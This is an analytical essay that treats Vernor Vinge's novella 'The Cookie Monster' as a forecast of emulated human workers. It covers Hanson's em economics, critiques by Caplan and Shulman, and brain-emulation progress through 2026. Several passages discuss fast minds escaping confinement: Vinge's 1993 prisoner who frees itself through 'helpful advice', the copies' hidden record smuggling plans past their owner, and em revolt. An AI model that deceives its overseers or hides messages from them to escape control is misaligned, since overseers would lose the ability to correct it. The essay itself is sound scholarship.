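# Vernor Vinge's "The Cookie Monster" (2003) as a Forecast of Simulated Minds Put to Work

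## The 2003 story and what it predicts

"The Cookie Monster" is a science-fiction novella by the American writer Vernor Vinge about office workers who discover that they are computer copies of real people. The magazine *Analog* published it in October 2003. It won the 2004 Hugo and Locus awards for best novella and was a finalist for the Nebula. Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until 2000 and won five Hugos in all. Outside fiction, he is known mostly for the "technological singularity", the idea that creating greater-than-human intelligence will bring changes nobody can foresee. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* says the idea became widespread in later science fiction. In a 2006 *New York Times* piece about the novella, Dave Itzkoff compared its heroine to Oedipa Maas, who follows a trail of clues across California in Thomas Pynchon's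 *The Crying of Lot 49*.

The story depends on emulation, which means modeling a particular person's brain on a computer closely enough that the model thinks and acts as that person would. Vinge calls such a model an "upload", and the economist Robin Hanson, who later worked out what an economy of such copies might look like, calls it an "em". A run lasts from the moment an operator starts a saved copy to the moment he stops it. Resetting a copy means stopping it and restarting it from the same saved state, so that it remembers nothing of the last run. Speed-up is the subjective time a copy lives through divided by the real time that elapses, so a copy that experiences 1,000 days in one real day has a speed-up of 1,000.

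### The plot

Dixie Mae Leigh is 24, with a bad temper and no degree. She believes it is June 2012 and she has just started in customer support at LotsaTech, the biggest technology company in the world, after six days of training. She answers written questions about a speech program and loves the job, which she hopes will lead to something better. Then she gets an insulting email that mentions a childhood secret almost nobody alive could know. It also hints at another building on the company's hillside campus, and she storms off to find the sender. Victor Smaley, a journalism student from the next cubicle, goes with her.

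In the second building, graduate students are marking an exam for Gerry Reich, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) who has contracts with LotsaTech and the government. Their clocks are a week behind Dixie Mae's. One of them, Ellen Garcia, suspects drugs and false memories. She drops that theory in a third building, where the group meets a second Ellen, who is a month into a surveillance project for the National Security Agency. The two Ellens share every memory up to the day they took Reich's recruitment test, and none after it. Everyone the group has met took the same test. They remember washrooms as clean as a hospital's and then a bus ride to work. They conclude that Reich scanned them there and is running the copies, very fast, as slave labour.

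Victor is Reich's informer. He is also a copy, and he expects Reich to merge him back into his original body afterwards. When the Ellens explain that by Reich's own theory nobody can load memories onto an existing brain, Victor panics and ends his own run. The women go on to an underground laboratory, where they find Rob Lusk, Reich's best graduate student, and Danny Eastland, a LotsaTech chemist whose murder Dixie Mae remembers reading about. Both men think it is September 2011 and the first day of a year-long project. With the women's help, they open a hidden record that earlier copies of themselves left for them. This is the "cookie" of the title, named after the small file that a website saves in one session and reads in the next. In its first line, the earlier copies welcome them to their 1,237th run.

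Nobody escapes. Dixie Mae and the exam-marking Ellen have half an hour left before their reset. Dixie Mae spends part of it helping to word the next email, because she knows best what will enrage her. She had done the same in an earlier run, writing the insults that sent her up the hill this time. The three women then walk back towards their desks. The surveillance Ellen will keep her memories for two more months, and Rob and Danny will keep theirs for a year, which gives them time to add to the record before they too are reset. The story ends with Dixie Mae thinking that the copies are learning a thousand times faster than Reich can think, and that one day they will come for him.

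### Four groups of workers

One of the Ellens compares Reich's system to "stateless servers", which keep no memory between one request or run and the next. The length of a run varies by job.

| Workers | Job | Length of run | Real time at a speed-up of 1,000 | Contact with outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support, a team of sixteen | Answering customers' questions | Seven days: six of training, one of work | 10 minutes | Customers' messages only; no phones |
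| Exam graders, about a dozen | Marking 107 exam books in cognitive science | One day | 1.4 minutes | Phones that seem to work; no web |
| Surveillance analysts, a mixed team of government staff and students | Studying one hour of network traffic on three topics | Three months | 2.2 hours | None: no phones, email or weekends off |
| Hardware researchers, two men | Improving the computer that runs everyone | One year | 8.8 hours | Monthly messages to Reich |

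The graders already know their subject, so one day is enough. Support staff must first learn the product. The analysts need months because Reich wants to know what careful human study would find that automatic filters miss. The government staff among them are patient enough to keep the students working. Research takes the longest. Rob's copy also starts with a motive, because UCLA expels doctoral students after seven years and Rob had one year left when Reich copied him.

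Reich stops most groups before they grow bored or suspicious, which is valuable in customer support because fresh workers give better service. Victor, still posing as a colleague, argues that good support costs more than customers will pay and that LotsaTech has hired people who cannot last: he will leave, others are too able, and Dixie Mae will explode at someone. He is probably right about flesh-and-blood employees, but the company can reset simulated ones and repeat their first day again and again. It pays no wages, because no copy runs long enough to collect them. On her first day, Dixie Mae is ready to spend a whole afternoon on how the program handles Norwegian vowels. At 1,000 times normal speed, her team of sixteen could complete about 143 runs in 24 hours, or nearly 2,300 first days of work.

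The system in Vinge's story repeats computation it could skip. The support workers relive their training in every run, although the system already stores a checkpoint for each simulated day. An owner who restarted them from the end of the sixth day would cut each run from seven days to one and get seven times the work from the same machine.

Longer runs require stricter isolation because the simulated calendar drifts from the real one. For a run of length *L* at speed-up *S*, the gap at the end is *L* − *L*/*S*. That is a little under one day for the graders, almost seven days for support and nearly a year for the researchers. Each run also restarts from its old date as real time passes, which adds a second error. A grader's run is short enough that she can make a few calls without noticing anything, particularly if they reach voicemail or, as happens to Ellen, a friend who took the same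 test and is also a copy. Allowing three months of calls would require convincing imitations of everyone she knows.

The hidden record gives the best evidence for the speed-up. Rob and Danny have finished 1,236 one-year runs. Their calendar starts in September, nine months before the graders' date of 15 June 2012. The record also includes a guess that Rob's first runs, which he did alone, took place in the summer of 2011, which would extend the interval to as much as twelve months. Dividing 1,236 years by those intervals gives an average speed-up of about 1,240 to 1,650. This estimate is uncertain because every clock in the story belongs to the simulation, so the real date could be later and the speed-up lower. Early machines were also weaker, so recent runs must have been faster than the average. Dixie Mae puts the speed-up at a thousand, and one Ellen puts it in the thousands.

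The hardware is a quantum computer built on almost a thousand litres of Bose condensate, matter whose atoms share a single quantum state. It provides a trillion effective qubits, the units of quantum information, and keeps its quantum state intact for almost fifty seconds at a time. At a speed-up of 1,650, fifty seconds is about 23 simulated hours, close to the interval between the daily checkpoints, though Vinge never draws the connection. Rob estimates that such a machine could hold about ten thousand emulations, but the Ellens correct him, saying it could hold a good deal fewer if it must also simulate a world for the emulations to live in.

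Reich built up to that machine in stages. In 2011 the best computer available could run only Rob, in the equivalent of a one-room apartment with a keyboard and a screen. Rob spent a simulated year designing better hardware. Reich built it, reset Rob, and presented the design to the next Rob as somebody else's breakthrough, to be improved on within another year. The better machine had room for Danny, and later ones had room for whole teams, whose research brings in money that pays for more and faster copies. Reich's next targets are far larger again. By the 1,237th run the two men have put in at most 2,472 researcher-years, and neither remembers more than one of them. Their knowledge survives in files, which Reich has to pass between runs if each is to build on the last. This is also his weak point, because the researchers use the files to pass along messages of their own.

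### Whether Vinge meant a forecast

In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, slides for a conference of computer-systems specialists, Vinge (2005) listed the story under "Nightmare analogies", beside our treatment of animals. He added that plenty of unpleasant jobs would very likely remain for "critters of about human intelligence". The entry appears in a part of the talk about software after the singularity, where he said speculation "naturally goes beyond futurology into fantasy". Earlier in the slides, he warned against any "single grand projection" and recommended a variety of credible scenarios, partly as a way of knowing which symptoms to watch for.

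Around 1998, replying to critics including Hanson, Vinge wrote that he did not know what the future held, and that playing with plausible scenarios was fun and sometimes useful. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he argued that a good science-fiction writer should always be considering alternative outcomes. He used the word "nightmare" for "The Cookie Monster", but he was bolder about *Rainbows End*, his 2006 novel set around 2025. In a 2008 interview with Locus, he called that book an "entirely straightforward extrapolation" of current trends.

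Vinge's nearest thing to a dated prediction is in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), where he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He still called the range "reasonable" in notes he wrote in 2003, the year of the novella, which appear in the reprint *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013). He stood by it again in a 2007 interview, Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*. The story's 2012 falls inside the range, but it is a date for brain emulation rather than superhuman intelligence. The essay lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that wake up, networks that wake up, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Copying a brain into a computer is not on the list. Three years after the novella, in *Shaun Farrell interviews Vernor Vinge* (Farrell, 2006),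 Vinge still found all the essay's routes plausible and could not say which would come first. None of this is evidence that he expected emulation by 2012.

The essay does contain the story's central conflict. Vinge argues that nobody can safely confine even a mind that is merely fast. He describes a person shut in their house, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner would find "helpful advice" to give the masters that happened to set the prisoner free. He calls such a mind "weak superhumanity", as distinct from a mind of a better kind, and doubts that speed alone achieves much, since a dog's brain run for a thousand subjective years might never reach a human insight. He also expects the fast mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million to one, three weeks outside is more than 57,000 years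 for the mind. Reich's resets address both burnout and escape, because a copy that starts over is never worn out and never has long enough to plan, but the hidden record lets the copies continue a plan from one run to the next.

Vinge also anticipated the jobs in another passage of the essay. He wrote that a world of superhuman minds would still have niches for automation of about human ability, and that some of the minds in them might be very human-like, but with a dedication that we would treat as mental illness. Dixie Mae's permanent first day produces the same dedication more gently. Vinge made the point about leftover jobs in his own voice in 1993 and again in 2005, so it is more likely to be his real opinion than anything about scanners or condensates.

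Vinge may have left AI out of the story more as a matter of craft than because he doubted it was possible. One Ellen remarks that nothing in Reich's theories would make true AIs possible, and the subject does not come up again. In September 2003, a few weeks before publication, Vinge told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that hard science fiction authors often use some device to keep superhuman minds away or offstage, so that they can still write about "human-size characters". Emulation works well as such a device. Vinge also wrote in his 2003 notes that the strongest argument against the singularity was that we might build the hardware and never learn to organise the parts. Emulation avoids this problem because a copied brain's parts are already organised.

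Vinge did not claim to have invented the labour system. When the Ellens realise what they are, they list earlier fiction with similar ideas. In Theodore Sturgeon's "Microcosmic God" (1941), a scientist breeds tiny, fast-living creatures that make inventions for him. Frederik Pohl's "The Tunnel Under the World" (1955) has a town whose people wake every morning on 15 June, with no memory of the day before, so that advertisers can test campaigns on them. Vinge's graders also work on 15 June. Daniel Galouye's *Simulacron-3* (1964) is about a simulated city built for market research. In David Brin's *Kiln People* (2002), people send out copies of themselves that last a day, and can take back the copies' memories in the evening, which Vinge's characters cannot do. The list also includes Vinge's own "deathcubes", which the Ellens connect with an isolated genius doing a century or so of forced research.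 Vinge's main addition was a scheme for assigning runs to jobs and using the output of one run to support the next.

### A scoring rule and eight claims

A premise is something Vinge must assume for the story to work. It counts as right only if it happened, and by the story's date if the story gives one. A consequence is something that any owner of workers who can be copied, stopped and restarted would have reason to do, or a problem that owner would run into. It can come true even if its premise fails, as long as some other technology supplies such workers. In that case, Vinge gets credit for predicting the pattern but not the mechanism. Plot devices, such as the trail of building numbers and the vault door at the end of it, don't count for or against the forecast.

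When it is unclear whether a detail is a prediction or a plot device, it helps to ask whether Reich would do the same thing if Dixie Mae were not investigating. He would still reset his workers, but he would not need the vault door. Later writers' arguments from similar ideas do not raise Vinge's score.

1. Emulation by about 2012 (premise). Reich can scan living adults in one visit, without their noticing, and the copies take themselves for the originals. The test is a working emulation of a human brain, whatever the method of scanning.
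2. Emulation before AI (premise). Copied people do the work because no artificial mind can. The test is which technology first does paid mental work at a human standard.
3. A speed-up near 1,000 (premise). The copies live through almost three years in each real day. The test compares the time a digital worker needs for a task with the time a person needs for the same task.
4. Copy-and-reset labour (consequence). An owner saves a capable worker once, starts copies on demand and throws away what each one remembers, because a fresh copy works better or costs less than an experienced one.
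5. The kinds of job (consequence). Digital workers go into customer support, exam marking, the analysis of intercepted communications, and research on the hardware they run on. This last job should feed back into their own number and speed.
6. Workers kept ignorant (consequence, with a plot device on top). Reich hides the truth because output depends on workers who believe in their future. The claim is that owners mislead digital workers about their situation in order to get better work from them; the perfect fake campus belongs to the mystery.
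7. Information leaking between runs (consequence, with a plot device on top). Where one run builds on the results of another, the workers can also pass along things the owner did not intend. The insulting email is only Vinge's way of getting Dixie Mae up the hill.
8. One secret owner taking the gains (premise, which the plot also needs for a villain). A single professor controls the technology and sells its output to customers who do not know what they are buying. Neither the copies nor the people he copied get a share. The test is how many owners there are, how much the public knows, and who receives the money.

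## Copied workers as economics: Hanson's "The Age of Em" and its critics, 1994–2018

Nine years before the novella, Robin Hanson worked out how a labour market of copied people might behave. In *If Uploads Come First*, an essay for the magazine *Extropy*, Hanson (1994) asked what would follow if engineers learned to copy brains before they learned to design intelligence. Some details resemble those of Vinge's laboratory. Pirates who stole one copy of a person could put millions of duplicates to work as slaves "in various hidden corners". Investors might try to alter a copy's values with crude drugs or torture, restarting from the same point until something worked.

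Hanson's acknowledgments thank Vernor Vinge for comments on drafts, so Vinge knew some version of this argument well before he wrote the story. Hanson also knew Vinge's fiction. The introduction to his 2016 book lists "Vinge 2003" among stories about emulations, and the date makes this almost certainly "The Cookie Monster". Because the two were in contact, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be. The contact doesn't prove that either man borrowed a particular idea, and Vinge had described a fast, imprisoned mind in 1993.

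Robin Hanson, by then an economist at George Mason University, published *The Age of Em* in 2016 and enlarged it by 18% for a 2018 paperback. He assumes that emulations are cheap, that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them, and then applies standard economics, physics and sociology. In his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has written on the ethics of emulation, called the book the first thorough treatment of what uploading means for a society.

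### From cheap copies to low wages

Hanson's 1994 argument starts with one uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care how many of her there are. When somebody offers to pay for a copy, she agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages, plus any money it starts with, cover some minimum. The copy could even borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings.

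As long as contract lawyers earn more than her minimum, she has the same reason to agree to another copy. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes the wage down, and the copying stops when the wage reaches that minimum. Even if most uploads find this reasoning repellent and refuse, a few who accept are enough to push the wage down this far, provided they cannot agree among themselves to keep wages high. A large share of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one woman.

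The argument also applies to trades that no upload has learned. If the going wage exceeds a copy's minimum plus the cost of training, somebody will lend the money for the training. One copy can then learn the job and many can do it, so training costs behave like the cost of writing software. If a job needs *T* days of training and an owner makes *N* copies of the trained worker, each of whom works for *w* days, each day of work takes 1 + *T*/(*Nw*) days of machine time. For Reich's support staff, who repeat their training in every run, the figure is seven days. If a thousand copies shared the same training, it would add less than nine minutes to each copy's machine time.

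In the 2016 book, Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities. This would happen once about 1,000 scanned people were competing for jobs and their owners had found about 1,000 useful small adjustments to copied minds. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, an interview with Klein (2016), he said more bluntly that wages would barely cover an em's cost of existing. Biological humans would lose their jobs but own the capital, so as a group they would become rich. Strong worldwide limits on copying could prevent all this, though Hanson thinks they would require a degree of surveillance that is hard to manage.

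### Speed, spurs and the working day

Hanson's typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed, the figure Dixie Mae guesses, but he reaches it by different reasoning. The cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed over a very wide range, so a subjective hour of thought costs about the same at any speed in that range, and other considerations determine the speed. Ems much slower than 1,000 would see their jobs change before their careers ended, and much faster ones would have trouble talking across a city. Light takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to travel 15 kilometres and back, which feels like a tenth of a second at a speed-up of 1,000, roughly the limit for easy conversation. Vinge's figure comes from an imaginary quantum computer, and Hanson's worked example in 1994 used 260, so the match isn't evidence for either figure.

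Hanson also expected the first uploads to gain little from great speed, because most of their colleagues, and most of the processes they managed, would still move at human speed. Vinge's choice of jobs avoids much of this problem. Exam books and an hour of stored network traffic can stay in memory for as long as a fast worker needs them. Customer support is harder, because if Dixie Mae asked a customer to clarify a question and the customer took one real minute to answer, she would wait almost 17 hours.

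The closest match to the story is Hanson's "spur", a copy that an em makes at the start of a working day and that ends, or retires to a much slower speed, by the time the day is over. Spurs do most of the work in his economy. Many of their tasks take one subjective hour, and using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three. Most of the saving probably comes from not running an em during its time off. An em who works 12 hours in 24 uses two hours of hardware for each hour of work, and more after adding days off, while a spur that stops when its task is done uses only one.

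An employer that ends a spur loses whatever the copy would have learned. If an hour of hardware costs one unit, ending the copy saves one or two units for each hour worked, so it is worthwhile only when an hour's experience is worth less than that. Hanson does not think this is true of every job. When a reader suggested switching on an emulated chef for a single recipe and then switching it off, he replied that in many jobs workers learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers.

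| | Vinge's workers | Hanson's ems |
|---|---|---|
| Usual speed-up | About 1,000 | About 1,000, within a range from a millionth to a million |
| Length of a run | One day to one year | Often an hour for spurs; up to a few centuries for ems with careers |
| Training | Support staff repeat it in every run | One copy trains, then many work |
| What they know | Nothing, until they find the hidden record | That they are copies, and usually what they are for |
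| Consent | None | Most remember agreeing to their purpose |
| Seller | One professor, in secret | Many competing firms and families of copies |
| Pay | None | Close to the cost of hardware |

### Whether an employer would need to lie

In an open market, an employer who can copy workers would gain little from deceit, because one capable volunteer for each job is enough. Hanson expected investors to search for people with "the most extreme and pliable values", since they would be most likely to repay their loans. In the book, most ems are copies of the thousand or so people who suit the work best. They remember agreeing to the task before they were copied, and they love their jobs.

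Low wages also remove most of the profit from slavery. A slave owner saves the wage he would pay a free worker, but he must pay to keep and guard the slave. If free copies already work for little more than the cost of their hardware, he gains little by enslaving them. Even at the top of Hanson's range, where the wage is four times the hardware cost, he gains at most three times that cost before paying for guards.

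Reich's position is different because he has no competitors. His customers pay what human work is worth to them, he pays for hardware, and he keeps the difference as long as nobody else has the machine. Hanson's argument about slavery describes a later stage, after rivals have driven prices down. Until then, secrecy is very valuable, and it makes honest recruitment dangerous because every volunteer would leave the laboratory knowing what Reich could do, so he would have to trust them all or keep them from finding out.

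His second reason for lying is to keep his workers fresh. Dixie Mae would lose her first-day hopes if she knew her run ended that night. But Hanson's employers get fresh workers without lying to them. They can return a depressed or lovesick em to a version saved before the trouble began, and they arrange for ems at the peak of their careers to remember plenty of recent leisure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a similar worker in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014). This emulation wakes well rested, remembers years of training followed by a holiday and a rousing speech, and is impatient to start. His memories are accurate because these things did happen once, to the person his employer copied. He knows he will end that evening, and employers have selected him partly because knowing this doesn't bother him.

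An employer therefore needs to lie to fresh workers only if they would mind the truth. Many people can do customer support or mark exams, so an honest employer could find someone who didn't mind. Research is harder to staff this way because Reich wants Rob in particular, and Rob's doctoral deadline motivates him only while he believes it is real.

Hanson takes the remaining case, theft, seriously. His ems fear "mind theft" more than the end of any one copy, because a thief gets the victim's secrets and expensive training along with the labour. In 1994 he imagined them living in bodies with skulls rigged to self-destruct if anyone broke in. Dixie Mae and the others are victims of this crime but have never heard of it, which makes them easier to fool than people who know that emulation exists. Hanson expects ems who meet anything odd to suspect a simulation, and to behave especially well in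 case someone is testing their loyalty.

Even Hanson's willing workers can be deceived. Ems agree in advance that others may sometimes test them in simulations they cannot tell from reality at the time. Hanson's economy thus includes Vinge's idea that owners will mislead digital workers about their situation, but Hanson's workers have consented to it.

### Caplan's docile workers

Bryan Caplan, another economist, admires Hanson. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes him saying that he usually responds to Hanson's research with "No way! Impossible!" and then thinks about it for years. He was harsher about the book in a list of ten objections on Econlib in June 2016, where he asked why employers would copy people with rich personalities. He argued that if only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humanity gets copied, most ems should come from the most robot-like people available, humble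 workaholics with little private life who serve without complaint. Hanson reasons from how humans usually behave, and Caplan thought this selection would make most of the resulting detail wrong.

Hanson answers in the book that employers select for productivity. He compares ems with Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state, and expects them to be smart, gritty and conscientious, but also more defiant of authority when young. In the comments under Caplan's post, a reader called George took up the point about docility and suggested that humans would control the ems from the start. Hanson replied that "controlling isn't always so easy" and asked him to consider how much control stockholders have over public companies.

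Whether Caplan or Hanson is right probably depends on the job. Obedience and stamina would be enough for marking exams, so Caplan's workers would do it well, but designing a faster computer requires people who will tell the boss that his idea is wrong. On either view, Reich chose badly when he scanned Dixie Mae. Caplan's employer and most of Hanson's would have rejected her, and her temper is the reason the workers in the story find each other.

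Caplan also objected to Hanson's cheerful account of em life. Hanson had argued that employers in advanced industries rarely use pain to motivate people today, which suggests that it doesn't work well. Caplan replied that free workers would simply quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not, worked hard because they feared execution. This is a good answer for workers whom somebody owns, but it fits poorly with his point about docility, since an owner of uncomplaining workaholics has little need for threats. Reich doesn't threaten his customer support workers, because it is easier to motivate them with hope as long as they stay ignorant of their situation.

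Hanson's 1994 discussion of revolt comes close to predicting how Vinge's story ends. He wrote that slaves and other sharply segregated classes have rebelled, while groups that live and trade among everyone else seldom do, so treating uploads as property "might be especially unwise". Caplan thought the ems' speed made the danger worse. He calculated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's wealth, the chance in a single human year would be around 40%, which implies about a hundred em generations a year. He didn't think this would happen, because he expected ems to be docile.

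In a 2010 paper, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman explained how copies might stay united in such a revolt. He argued that competition would favour groups of related copies who were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group would coordinate unusually well, and could become dangerous if its aims differed from those of humans. Dixie Mae and the exam-marking Ellen behave like members of such a group when they work on a plan that only later copies can finish.

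### Whether ending a copy kills anyone

Hanson's view of what it means to end a copy has changed little since 1994. He imagined then a venture in which a copy would probably fail, run out of money and face eviction from its hardware. Some people would refuse the venture because they would regard eviction as death. Others would mind it no more than forgetting a party at which they had drunk too much, since "they" would lose only the experience since the last copying. He expected the second attitude to spread because people who held it would make more copies. In "The Age of Em" (2016), ems decide whether to end a spur by asking, "Do I want to remember this?"

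Shulman and Hanson had also discussed the subject in 2008, in the exchanges that Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues collected as a book. Their pieces included Shulman's "'Evicting' Brain Emulations" and Hanson's "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap".

Hanson's argument is strong as a prediction of what ems would come to believe but weak as a defence of the practice, because the selection he describes would spread the belief whether or not it was true. Bostrom discusses the same workers under the heading "Voluntary slavery, casual death". He accepts that they may face the end of the day calmly but still calls it death.

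The comparison with the party depends on somebody waking up the next morning who remembers everything up to the first drink, as a spur's original does. But the original makes the decision beforehand, and the spur reaches the end of the hour. When the spur has lived for only an hour and agreed to the arrangement, the loss does look small, and Hanson's description seems fair. It fits Vinge's graders less well, since they lose a day without having agreed to anything. It hardly fits Rob at all, because each of his resets erases a year, nobody who shares his past chose that, and Reich gets the benefit.

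Vinge's characters are also divided on the question. They call their situation slavery, but they welcome one another to their 1,237th run as though they had lived through the earlier runs and forgotten them. The hidden record makes this easier to believe because it saves what they care about from each run.

In *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), Sandberg proposes assuming that an emulation could have every mental property of the brain it copies, and treating it accordingly unless there is evidence against this. Under that rule, a copy of someone who wants to go on living has the same claim to be asked as the original would. Hanson's spurs usually gave their answer before they were copied. He asks readers who dislike the spurs' world to first consider it from its inhabitants' point of view. If they still want to disown such descendants, he writes, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong"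 (quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter).

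## How far brain emulation has come, 2008–2026

Vinge's story and Hanson's economics both assume that somebody can copy a brain. In the story, Reich does this in 2011. By December 2026 nobody had copied a human brain or even a mouse's, and the one company that announced an "uploaded" fruit fly had conceded that the fly was not a full copy. Vinge's date was too early, probably by several decades.

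Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the technical problem in their 2008 Oxford roadmap. An emulation needs a scan fine enough to show how the brain's cells connect, a model of how each type of cell responds to its inputs, and a computer that can run all the cells together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes to the roadmap an estimate of a roughly 50% chance of emulation by 2064, 52 years after the story is set.

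### From a fly to a person

A scan at this level destroys the brain. Technicians fix the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every cell from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them. Reich's method, which copies people without their noticing, has no real counterpart. Functional MRI works on living people, but it averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons at a time. Hanson was closer to current practice, since he expected the first scans to destroy the brain.

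The largest brain with a finished connectome is the adult fruit fly's. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of one female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, the connections between neurons. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), correcting the map took 33 person-years. Reconstructing one fly neuron took more than 11 hours of human work in 2018, and FlyWire cut this to 19 minutes.

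In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. Its researchers recorded the neurons' activity in the living animal, using a protein that brightens when a cell is active, and then sliced and imaged the same tissue. The cube contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a whole fly brain, but it is only 0.2% of the mouse's brain. Software found 523 million synapses in it. By January 2025 people had checked about 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output.

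| Brain | Neurons | Volume | Mapped down to synapses | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | 0.002 mm³ | All, in about ten animals | About half |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | All | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 420–500 mm³ | 1 mm³ | About a million |
| Human | About 86 billion | 1–1.4 million mm³ | 1 mm³, with 104 cells fully checked | About 100 with one probe |

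A human brain has about 614,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, but 25 to 35 million times the volume, because human neurons are larger and further apart. Microscopes have to image that whole volume. Storing a scan of a fly brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres takes about 80 terabytes, and a human brain would take 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging a human brain within a decade would require 30,000 electron microscopes.

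Recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron, by one estimate, down from $16,500 for the first worm connectome. At $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. For a whole mouse brain, Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Better software has since brought proofreading costs close to imaging costs for samples of about a cubic millimetre. If that held for the whole brain, imaging and proofreading would together cost roughly $400–600 million.

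These figures are hard to turn into a date. Researchers published the first worm connectome in 1986 and the fly's, with about 470 times as many neurons, 38 years later. At that pace, a human map would arrive a little after 2100. Progress will probably be faster, because AI now does most of the tracing. MIT's McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect a map of the mouse brain, which has about 500 times as many neurons as the fly's, to take 10 to 15 years. For brains of fewer than a million neurons, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes faithful emulation as possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* calls human emulation "likely a few decades away".

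### Why a wiring map is not enough

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not most of what determines how strongly one affects another. Electron microscopes reveal little about the receptors at a synapse or the ion channels that make a neuron easy or hard to excite. They also miss the chemicals that spread through the brain and change how whole circuits behave. Researchers have had the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but BAAIWorm, one of the best recent simulations, models 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons and reproduces only its zigzag crawl towards food.

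The best case for wiring alone is a 2024 model of the fly brain by Philip Shiu and colleagues. Each neuron in it follows a very simple rule. Its voltage *V* rises with input and leaks back towards a resting level *V*₀:

*τ* d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*₀) + input

When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The effect of one neuron on another is *W* × *n* × *s*, where *n* is the number of synapses between them in the connectome and *s* is +1 if the first neuron excites or −1 if it inhibits. Shiu's team fitted only *W*, a single number for the entire brain, so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 pulses a second drove a feeding neuron to about 80% of its maximum rate. They then compared 164 of the model's predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, with experiments on real flies, and 91% were correct.

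This is an impressive result for a model with only one fitted parameter. But the circuits it covers link a sensation to a reflex, and wiring should matter most in circuits of that kind. The model's neurons are silent until stimulated. It doesn't represent hunger, so its response to sugar is the same whether the fly is starved or full. Its synapses never change, so it cannot learn, and a copy of Dixie Mae with the same limitation could not complete her six days of training.

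Measuring the missing properties would require recordings of the living brain, and nobody has recorded even 90% of any animal's neurons at once. In mice, light scatters too much for microscopes to resolve individual cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues think that full recordings of a human brain will never be feasible, so researchers would have to learn from small animals how to predict a cell's behaviour from its structure, then apply what they learn to people. Some early support comes from slices of mouse cortex, where the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength.

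### The fly of March 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* reports that the chief executive, Michael Andregg, then seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fly. The posts drew millions of views.

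Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. Eon joined Shiu's brain model to a published model of fly vision and a published simulation of the fly's body. Brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. For example, virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae, and activity spreads through the brain model to a few "descending" neurons, which carry commands to the body. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each of these would affect movement. A real fly has more than a thousand descending neurons. The walking came from separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies. The visual activity in the video was "somewhat 'decorative'" because it hardly affected what the fly did.

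Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, answered with a parody. Her team connected a simulated worm connectome to a virtual fly body and trained a network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. A reviewer of the paper, *The digital sphinx*, called it a "reduction-to-triviality exercise". Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report, partly agreed, saying that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggesting that it be called a digital twin or an embodied model.

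Brunton's worm shows that a walking body is poor evidence about the brain attached to it. Eon's brain model may still have contributed, since the paths from sugar to feeding and from dust to grooming run through circuits that Shiu's team had already tested. But those tests date from 2024, and the video adds little to them. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, proposed a stricter standard under which the model's internal activity should match a living fly's and an upload should carry the memories of one individual, as both of Vinge's Ellens do.

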